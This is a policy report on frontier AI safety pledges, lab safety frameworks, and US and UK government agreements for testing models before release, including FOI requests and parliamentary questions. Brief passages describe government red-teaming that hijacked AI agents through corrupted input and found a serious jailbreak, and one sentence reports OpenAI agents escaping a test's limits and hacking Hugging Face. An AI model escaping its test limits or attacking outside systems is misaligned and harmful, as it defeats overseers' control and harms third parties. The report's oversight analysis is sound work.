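Other companies had similar or worse records. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after release, and published none for GPT-4.1, which the company said was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text partly supports that defence, since it covers only models that match the most advanced. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it by the time of the letter. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

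### How the other signatories met the deadline

The promise to publish a framework is easier to check because it has a deadline and requires a document. Wang and colleagues suggested a similar deadline for future pledges, with a transparency report due six months after each pledge.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, assessed the original 16 companies just after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It reported in a press release that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment (The Midas Project, 2025). Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades reflect the quality of the frameworks as well as whether they exist, so a company with a low grade had not necessarily missed the deadline. Google had released the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and a second on 4 February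 2025.

By December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework.

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
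| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Records differ on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a check of eight companies by a group that campaigns on AI risk, counts it as published. The institute also credits Anthropic and xAI with putting most of their frameworks into practice, but bases this on what the companies told it in a survey.

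Some of the published frameworks omit things the companies promised in Seoul. METR found conditions for halting a model's development in only eight of the 12. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none. It found capability thresholds in nine, though the Seoul text lets companies define their thresholds in other ways. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored all 12, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

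Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and, as Kahn and Nolan described it, would consider releasing a model with "critical" risks if a competitor had already released a similar one. By July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies could argue that the Seoul text lets them change their approaches if they explain why. But if they can also change their promise not to build a model whose risks are intolerable, then that promise, the strongest in the commitments, has little force.

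### From summit pledges to legal duties

Parts of the Seoul commitments have since become formal obligations in Europe and California. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. This requirement is a stricter version of the Seoul thresholds.

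They also commit to sending the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model covered by the code's safety chapter, explaining how they assessed and reduced its risks. These reports create a record that did not exist for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but the public cannot normally read them. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, is outside the EU and does not receive them either.

California's SB 53 puts more on the public record by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that ignored its own framework would be breaking the law in California but would face only criticism under the Seoul commitments.

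SB 53 also addresses both main complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers must publish a report by the day they deploy a new frontier model, and the largest must include summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators or to give the model to a government. Large developers also send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the public has no right to request these summaries.

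The laws seem to have prompted companies to write more detailed frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published these as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Companies made further voluntary pledges at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, mainly to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These pledges are not known to have changed the Seoul terms on thresholds, safety reports or outside testing.

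## US testing agreements announced without their texts

NIST has announced agreements under which five labs will let its testing centre examine their models before release. The Seoul commitments contain no such promise, but their text is public, whereas neither NIST nor the labs appear to have published these agreements. The public knows their terms only from two press notices, a few remarks by the parties and some evidence of the testing that followed.

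### The two announcements

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. NIST updated the page in February 2025, two weeks after the change of administration, but the notice it emailed to subscribers in 2024 contains the same sentence about access.

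OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed on X that the company had agreed to "pre-release testing of our future models", as quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. No lab made such a direct statement about the supposed promise at Bletchley.

The second notice, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026), announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It explains how testing works in more detail than the first but omits the same terms.

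| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Purpose | Safety research, testing and evaluation | National security testing and related research |
| When testing happens | Before and after public release | Before and after public release |
| Models covered | "Major new models" | "AI models", with no threshold |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
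| Other participants | The UK institute, on feedback to the companies | Evaluators from across the US government |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Notice period, right to publish, termination, consequences of refusal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Neither notice makes clear how firm the promise is. A memorandum that "establishes the framework" for access might oblige a lab to hand over each major model, or it might only set out a procedure for doing so when the lab chooses. The 2026 agreements "enable" evaluation before release, which is just as ambiguous. Altman's phrase is more definite, but it comes from a post on X, not from the agreement. The line about reduced safeguards describes what developers often do, so it doesn't show that CAISI can require it.

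NIST also reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This is good evidence that labs shared some models before release, perhaps including models they never meant to sell. But the total also includes evaluations done after deployment, so it has the same weakness as the British totals.

The May announcement, the only official description of the new terms, soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the department's link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The deletion did not itself end the agreements, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer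 that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

### What the renegotiation could have changed

The May notice's only sentence on the 2024 deals states that the parties had renegotiated them to reflect CAISI's directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). New memoranda therefore exist, but officials have not described any clause that differs from the old ones.

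The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, so the parties presumably finished the later version after that, but the date is also uncertain. The testing that NIST described in September 2025 could have taken place under either version.

In its 2024 notice, NIST wrote about safety risks and said it planned to work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies. In its 2026 notice, it wrote about national security and did not mention Britain. These differences may mean that the new memoranda narrow the subjects of testing and drop the British role. The terms may also have barely changed, with a new administration's press office describing them differently. The 2024 memoranda may already have allowed classified testing without NIST mentioning it.

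Both notices would read exactly as they do now even if the original memoranda let the institute publish its findings and the new ones gave each lab a veto, which would be a serious loss to the public. The same is true if the government had won a longer testing period, or if a lab had won the right to leave at a week's notice.

### A second channel for access

Since May, the main changes have come from outside CAISI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to "covered frontier models" before selected "trusted partners" could use them. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the order rules out mandatory licensing, but the disadvantages of staying out could make participation close to compulsory in practice.

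The order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set the threshold for a covered model, as a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes. CAISI is not among these agencies, though Transformer reported that it would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Nobody has explained publicly whether the 30 days replace the testing periods in CAISI's agreements, run alongside them or apply only to labs that have no agreement.

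The White House also had no plans to release the new framework, which several technology companies reviewed in Washington on 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried that firms outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

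The government can also stop a release by other means. On 12 June another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, used export controls against Anthropic. The company suspended worldwide access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that litigates over government power. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Refusing a CAISI test was probably not the cause, since Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before. Still, any lab considering refusing a "voluntary" test now knows that another office in the same department can use export controls against it.

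In June the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST still posted a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AISI of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July, which is cited in a letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The story also says, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

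A bill in Congress would give CAISI a basis in law, but labs could still refuse to share their models. Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) that the House science committee advanced the bill on 25 June. According to Transformer, it would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but leave its work much the same.

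### Requests for the texts

Nobody appears to have obtained any of the CAISI agreements under the US Freedom of Information Act. Someone may have requested them without publicizing it, and NIST could have refused or not answered. Long waits are common. The government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*.

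In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for records about the US AI Safety Institute. Its first request was for messages between the institute's staff and members of its industry consortium that contained terms such as "misinformation". Such a search might turn up emails with labs, but it did not target the testing agreements.

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the White House framework, the terms of participation and the names of the companies involved. It sued on 1 September. NIST is not one of the four agencies, so Protect Democracy might not obtain the CAISI memoranda even if it wins completely.

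The government sent the group 132 pages in mid-September. The AI critic Marcus (2026) described them as a "very partly" revealed framework in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also reached an agreement about the key documents that month, but the administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

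The refusal came on 30 October with an index of the documents, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a little-known news site, summarises. The government withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and privilege |
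| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Privilege |
| 28 messages to labs naming trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 pages | National security, the same statute, and confidential commercial information |

Although the government released none of the records, the index confirms that a written framework exists, gives its date and length, and shows that officials were clearing outside partners by June. The national security exemption covers properly classified information, but in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", which suggests that it was unclassified then. Officials may have classified the document later, or only some of it may be classified. No court is known to have ruled on the refusal.

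### How the commercial exemption would apply

If someone asked NIST for the CAISI agreements, the labs would probably rely on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court made the exemption easier to use by rejecting an older requirement to show substantial competitive harm.

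An access agreement would easily meet parts of this test. Its terms concern a lab's products, so they are probably commercial, and the labs seem to keep them private. NIST may well have promised confidentiality, though the public can't check that either.

The case for withholding the terms is weakest on whether NIST "obtained" them from the lab. A description of how OpenAI protects its unreleased models clearly came from OpenAI. But a negotiated notice period is partly NIST's work, so a requester could argue that the exemption does not cover it. The government might reply as it did about the trusted partners. Officials wrote those messages, but the government applied Exemption 4 because the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. That argument is stronger for a customer's name than for a termination clause.

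Two other rules favour the requester. An agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016 it has also been allowed to withhold exempt information only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. But NIST would normally notify the lab before releasing its commercial information, and the lab could object or go to court. The most likely good result for a requester is a redacted agreement that shows the general terms but not the security arrangements.

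### Evidence from tests and system cards

Without the agreements' texts, outsiders can still look for signs that testing took place. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reported that CAISI, working with AISI, had found security issues in both companies' systems. The notice is short and refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

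CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that those posts contain far more. OpenAI said its work with NIST uncovered two new vulnerabilities. Its engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined them with a known technique for hijacking AI agents, which feeds the agent corrupted material, and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. This is strong evidence of serious access, because finding such a chain of flaws requires more than asking a chatbot a few questions. But CyberScoop's account does not establish whether the researchers found the chain before the product's release, so it cannot show that OpenAI kept a promise of early access.

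Anthropic wrote that it had given American and British researchers access to Claude at different stages of development, and to the classifier that detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safeguards. The researchers found a jailbreak so serious that the company rebuilt its safeguard system instead of patching it. The phrase "different stages of development" suggests they had access before release, though Anthropic could have meant early versions of updates to a model already on sale.

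Both companies chose what to publish, and neither had much reason to describe a model it had withheld or a finding it had ignored. CAISI's reports provided a partial check, since the centre could describe its access itself. After the June pause, the best remaining source is often the lab's system card, or model card. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

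CAISI may have found nothing, found faults the labs could not discuss, or not tested those models early enough to be included. Transformer treats the difference as a sign that the British institute is better at this work. The difference could also reflect the American centre's move into classified testing, because classified findings would not appear in a public document.

### Tracing the tests of GPT-5.6

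OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released to the public on 9 July 2026, shows how far this kind of reconstruction can go. The Axios report from May describes OpenAI's partnership with CAISI as ongoing, so an agreement was in force at the time. The next step is to look for evidence of access before the release.

Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI ahead of GPT-5.6's launch, and Transformer describes the administration as first delaying the model and then approving it. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed to limit distribution of its most advanced models to partners vetted by the government. If GPT-5.6 was one of those models, some customers may have been using it before its public release. A test in early July would then have come after the first outside use but before the public release.

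The testers are harder to identify. OpenAI's card credits Britain's AISI with findings, so AISI probably tested the model before release, although labs can revise a card after publishing it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government's early involvement is well supported, but nothing public shows that CAISI tested GPT-5.6. Such testing is plausible, since Transformer's sources say the centre was still testing frontier models, but Transformer also reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision to delay and approve this one. No record shows how long any testers had the model, or whether OpenAI removed its safeguards for them.

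Verifying testing was much easier in 2024, when NIST itself confirmed the joint pre-release test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI has since reached agreements with three more labs, but the public can now verify less about a major release than it could when only two labs had agreements.

Google is a partial exception. According to Forlini, it announced on 21 July 2026 that it had given the government a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. This is evidence that Google is cooperating, but Forlini does not name CAISI, and Google could have given access under the White House framework instead.

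### Which terms need to stay secret

The case for keeping test results confidential is strong. Publishing the attack on OpenAI's agents before the company had fixed the flaws would have given criminals a working method. Labs also have secrets to protect, including launch dates, customer lists and the design of their safeguards. Because they take part voluntarily, they can respond to leaks by sharing less. OpenAI gave the British government prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails and internal policy documents. Anthropic concluded from its own experience that deeper access helps government testers find more sophisticated faults. A lab that expected such material to become public would have good reason to offer little more than a filtered chatbot.

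These reasons apply much less to the basic terms of an agreement. Knowing that a lab must give 30 days' notice, or that CAISI may publish after a fix, would hardly help an attacker. Those terms would help the public tell whether a given test came late and whether the government or the lab chose not to disclose the result.

Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot properly oversee the White House framework without seeing its terms, and that companies left out of it cannot know why. The same arguments apply to CAISI's agreements. Senator Budd, a Republican who supports the administration's security aims, wrote that open findings help other researchers and asked that CAISI be free to publish where possible. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, warned the government that it would probably lose the public's trust through unaccountable control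 of AI.

A letter that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published in August asked the administration to explain its policy on access to models in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Dividing CAISI's agreements in the same way could be a practical compromise. The public part would cover the models included, notice periods, publication rights and exit terms, and the annex would cover test methods and security arrangements. Some labs might still resist, because publication would let anyone compare how much access each lab had given.

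## UK memoranda with AI labs and requests for information about access

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AISI until July 2026, published its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full on GOV.UK, while the American testing agreements remain unpublished. But the British memoranda are general statements of cooperation, and none obliges a lab to share a model before release. If firmer terms exist, they are in documents the government has not published. Parliamentarians and members of the public have asked for more detail, with little success.

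### What the memoranda promise on safety

The verbs in these documents matter more than the topics, since a company that agrees to "explore" something has agreed to very little.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one sentence on safety. Under it, the department and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration", through the company's partnership with AISI, to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the document, so "continue" is the company's own confirmation that it was already working with AISI. The sentence adds no new undertaking and does not mention testing or unreleased models.

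DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer. The company and the government "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks". Everything specific in that section follows the words "may include", so the text does not commit OpenAI to a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research or work on safeguards.

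DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the only one of the three memoranda that mentions giving AISI access to models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Work with AISI | "will continue their research collaboration" | "may include expanding the existing partnership" | "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models" |
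| Public services | "are collaborating to explore" AI tools that help people find government information | "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for AI in government and business | "will explore" a version of Gemini for government departments |
| Investment and infrastructure | "exploring additional opportunities", including secure supply chains | "may include exploring" a part in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | "support the launch" of automated laboratories |
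| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

All three memoranda describe themselves as voluntary and not legally binding. Each is also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, and Google DeepMind's specifies "existing or future" ones. A lab could therefore have binding duties under another agreement, which the memorandum would not affect. Lawyers add "without prejudice" routinely, so it is not evidence that a binding access agreement exists.

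### "Priority technical access"

Google DeepMind's promise comes at the end of a sentence about joint research on safety, security and resilience. The text does not define "priority" or "technical", and does not mention access before release.

Sunak's phrase in June 2023 was "early or priority access", but the memorandum promises AISI only "priority" access. Under the same memorandum, British scientists are to receive "priority access" to Google DeepMind's latest research tools, such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. There the phrase seems to mean a place near the front of the queue. If it means the same for AISI, Google DeepMind could keep its promise without sharing an unreleased model.

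Both sides probably had something closer to access before release in mind, since anyone can use a released model and priority would be of little use to a testing institute if it began on launch day. Even on that reading, the memorandum sets an expectation about future models, not a duty to supply each one. It also sets no minimum time for testing, so Google could hand over a model the evening before its launch without contradicting the text.

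The memorandum is also unusual in its duration and its named party. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, which puts its end around December 2028, although the published text gives no signing date. Demis Hassabis signed for the company, which the document identifies as Google LLC of Mountain View, California, and then calls "Google DeepMind". Google would therefore find it hard to argue that the promise covers only models built in London.

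The wording of a lab's memorandum has been a poor guide to how much access the lab gives. OpenAI's is the most weakly worded of the three, yet by September 2025 the company had described giving the British government models with no guardrails. Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it, in the same year that it signed the most strongly worded memorandum.

### Research partnerships announced without their texts

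On the day DSIT published its memorandum with Google DeepMind, the company and AISI announced a separate memorandum on research. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, said the partnership would include "sharing access to our proprietary models, data and ideas". The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions "shared access to data and ideas" but not models. The institute's writer may have shortened the list. Neither announcement reproduces the memorandum, so a reader cannot check which description is closer to it.

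Even the company's version is about access for research. The topics include monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the text it produces as it works through a problem, and simulating how AI might affect the economy. This research may require access that ordinary customers lack, but not necessarily access to an unreleased model. Isaac and Larter write that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models", but on that wording AISI could have received the models before or after launch.

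In May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with the American institute, CAISI, and the British one, AISI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) described the British agreement as similar to the American one, but Microsoft's account describes different work under each. With CAISI, the company would develop shared methods, datasets and procedures for attacking AI systems to find their faults. With AISI, it would research ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and study how chatbots interact with users in "sensitive contexts".

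Microsoft's opening sentence covers both institutes and mentions "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models", so the plan includes some testing by AISI. But Microsoft does not say that AISI will receive models before release. NIST did mention pre-release access in its notice about the American agreement, and there appears to be no equivalent British notice.

The government has signed memoranda with other companies too. A parliamentarian asked how many of the department's AI memoranda were with companies headquartered in Britain. Narayan (2026) replied in March 2026, in *Government Departments*, without giving a number. Narayan listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic, and said all five had a "significant office presence or headquarters" in Britain. The list does not include Meta or xAI, so Britain seems to have had no such memorandum with either as of that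 month.

### Promises to public services

Most of the text in the three memoranda is unrelated to testing. OpenAI's memorandum mentions possible projects in justice, defence and education technology. Under its memorandum, Google DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. None of the three commits a company to invest a stated sum, and Google DeepMind's rules out any financial commitment.

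Anthropic announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, initially to help people find work, and presented the project as building on the February 2025 memorandum. This is evidence that the public services part of the memorandum led to a project, but it doesn't show whether AISI got access to unreleased models, because a company can build a chatbot for the government without giving that access.

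In July 2025, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called OpenAI's memorandum "very thin on detail", according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. The article also said the memorandum had no performance measures, and linked this to its being voluntary. That is a weak excuse, because the Seoul commitments were also voluntary and set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks.

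In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a reply republished by Parallel Parliament, Narayan referred the questioner to the memoranda on GOV.UK and gave examples of current work. Narayan named no deliverables but did not say there were none.

### The request about OpenAI's memorandum

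That same month, the consultancy Valliance publicised DSIT's answer to a freedom of information request about the OpenAI memorandum. DSIT said it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The answer covered roughly the first seven months of the agreement.

*UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Valliance's questions covered the government's priorities for the work with OpenAI, the number of projects past the experimental stage, and the likely timing of any public benefit. The firm calls itself "AI-native" and has a commercial interest in how quickly organisations adopt AI. Its co-founder, Tarek Nseir, used the reply to argue that the government was failing to deliver. But the department wrote the words about trials, so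 the firm's motives don't make them less reliable.

Neither report quotes an explanation from the department. The closest one on the official record is Narayan's answer about deliverables on 18 March, five days before UKTN's story. The minister pointed to OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice, which was meant to "support businesses with AI innovation", and to its work with AISI. Narayan thus described an active partnership, but not trials by DSIT.

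The reply is good evidence that DSIT had run no trial that it regarded as part of the memorandum. UKTN's headline goes further than the reply supports, because another department could have tried OpenAI's products without DSIT counting it. The reply also doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise. The company had agreed to help identify opportunities, and the memorandum said only that the collaboration "may include" cross-government projects.

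The reply is not evidence of whether OpenAI withheld unreleased models from AISI. Valliance's questions were about public services, and an official answering them would have had no reason to search AISI's test records. If "trials" had included safety tests, the reply would be hard to reconcile with Narayan's statement, that same month, that OpenAI had fixed dozens of faults with AISI's help before releasing its models. Those tests may also have taken place under the older partnership that the memorandum mentions.

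### What ministers have told Parliament about access

The most direct attempt to find out which labs share unreleased models was a written question about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In his answer on 14 January 2026, the minister, Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", citing "commercial and security sensitivities", and said AISI aims to publish results where possible, according to Parallel Parliament. The question was based on the premise that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release. Narayan did not confirm or correct this, so the exchange is not official evidence that the test happened.

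The reasons Narayan gave make sense for an unannounced model, since confirming a test would reveal that the model exists. They are weaker here because the question was about models already public. A one-word answer for each lab would have disclosed no test results. It might still have embarrassed a lab that had given no access, and AISI would then have had to ask that lab for its next model.

Another question, in February, was about what information DSIT held on AISI's assessment of Grok, xAI's model. Narayan (2026) replied on 5 March, in *Grok*, with the same sentence about running commentary, which leaves unclear whether AISI had assessed Grok.

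Less than two weeks later, in the 18 March answer, Narayan stated that OpenAI and Anthropic had each dealt with dozens of vulnerabilities "before releasing their models". A further answer on 27 March, also on Parallel Parliament, described "a large number" of vulnerabilities that labs "such as OpenAI and Anthropic" had fixed before release. These statements strongly suggest, but do not prove, that AISI had examined both companies' models before release. AISI could have found a fault in a model that was already on sale, and the lab could have fixed it before releasing the next one.

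By July 2026 ministers had confirmed early access to two named Anthropic models and, in general terms, to the core frontier models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These statements answer much of the January question for two of the four labs it named. No minister is known to have made a similar statement about xAI or Meta. Those labs may have given AISI no access, or they may have asked the government not to mention the access they gave.

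Other questions have produced less information. In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked the government to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect risks to the public. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. The reply included no assessment of compulsory testing.

### Committees and the institute

Parliamentary committees can press harder than individual members because they can question witnesses in person and follow up on evasive answers. They have still had some trouble reaching AISI.

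On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a response. AISI had then suggested a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote.

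AISI gave evidence alongside senior officials on 13 October, the same day as the four labs, according to the committee, which is now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. MPs heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from the companies, and finally from the institute. This order let MPs compare the accounts on the spot, which a written answer doesn't allow.

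In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter dated 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan how much confidence the government had in developers' testing before release, and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The letter requested a reply within two weeks. It did not ask which models AISI had received or on what terms.

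The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in its November report that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". The published memoranda are consistent with that conclusion, since a lab could refuse to give AISI access to its next model without violating the wording of any of them.

### How to request an access agreement

Anyone using the Freedom of Information Act 2000 to request the agreement, if there is one, under which Anthropic lets AISI test its models must first find the right department. DSIT "existed until 2026", according to its GOV.UK page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, and three departments took over its work. A request about testing Claude now belongs with the Cabinet Office. A request about Anthropic's GOV.UK assistant might also go to the Cabinet Office, which leads on the use of AI in the public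 sector, or to the culture department, which took over the Government Digital Service.

In September 2025 someone made a similar request to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), asking for all its "access agreements", memoranda and contracts with 14 companies, including Anthropic's American and British entities. DCMS's *FOI2025/08916* (2025) records that the department refused on cost. Central government can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, calculated as 3.5 days of one person's time, including the time needed to establish whether it holds the information. The department suggested asking about two or three companies instead. DCMS was not responsible for AISI at the time, so even a full answer would probably have revealed nothing about model testing.

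A better request would name AISI, one company and one type of document. No published reply from DSIT appears to cover AISI's access agreements, although departments do not publish all their replies.

Officials then search for recorded information, which includes emails and drafts as well as signed documents. If they find the agreement, they check whether an exemption covers all or part of it. These are the exemptions most likely to matter:

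| Exemption (section of the Act) | Do officials weigh the public interest? | What it might cover in an access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and commercial interests (43) | Yes | Launch plans or the design of a lab's safeguards |
| Confidence (41) | Not as a separate step, because the law of confidence has its own public interest defence | Technical details that the lab supplied in confidence |
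| Security bodies (23) | No | Passages from an intelligence agency such as GCHQ |
| National security (24) | Yes | Methods for testing a model's help with weapons or hacking |
| International relations (27) | Yes | Arrangements with the American institute |
| Policy in development (35) | Yes | Advice to ministers about the agreement, more than the agreement itself |

DSIT's *Response* (2025) shows how the department applied most of these grounds. The requester had asked for briefings and notes from meetings that the minister Peter Kyle held in 2024 with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies. DSIT confirmed that it held them and released part of the material. It withheld the rest on seven grounds: all of those in the table except confidence, plus personal data and the fact that one document was already online. The reply took 38 working days instead of the usual 20. The law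 allows extra time when officials need to weigh the public interest.

### Weighing the public interest

Where the public interest test applies, the department must release the information unless the case for withholding it is stronger. DSIT applied the test four times in its reply about the meetings and decided to withhold the information each time. It gave general reasons for openness, such as transparency and accountability, and slightly more specific reasons for secrecy.

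On commercial interests, DSIT argued that release would expose how companies had developed their technologies and make them less willing to talk to the government. The second argument would be stronger for AISI than for a minister's meeting, because AISI depends on the labs' goodwill. But a requester could challenge a refusal because DSIT's reasoning begins with what disclosure "could potentially" do, while the Act protects information only if release "would, or would be likely to" cause harm.

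On national security, the department cited attacks on national infrastructure and the "mosaic effect", in which hostile people combine a released document with other public information. Infrastructure attacks have little to do with a contract for testing chatbots, but the mosaic effect could apply, since several agreements read together might reveal when labs planned to launch new models.

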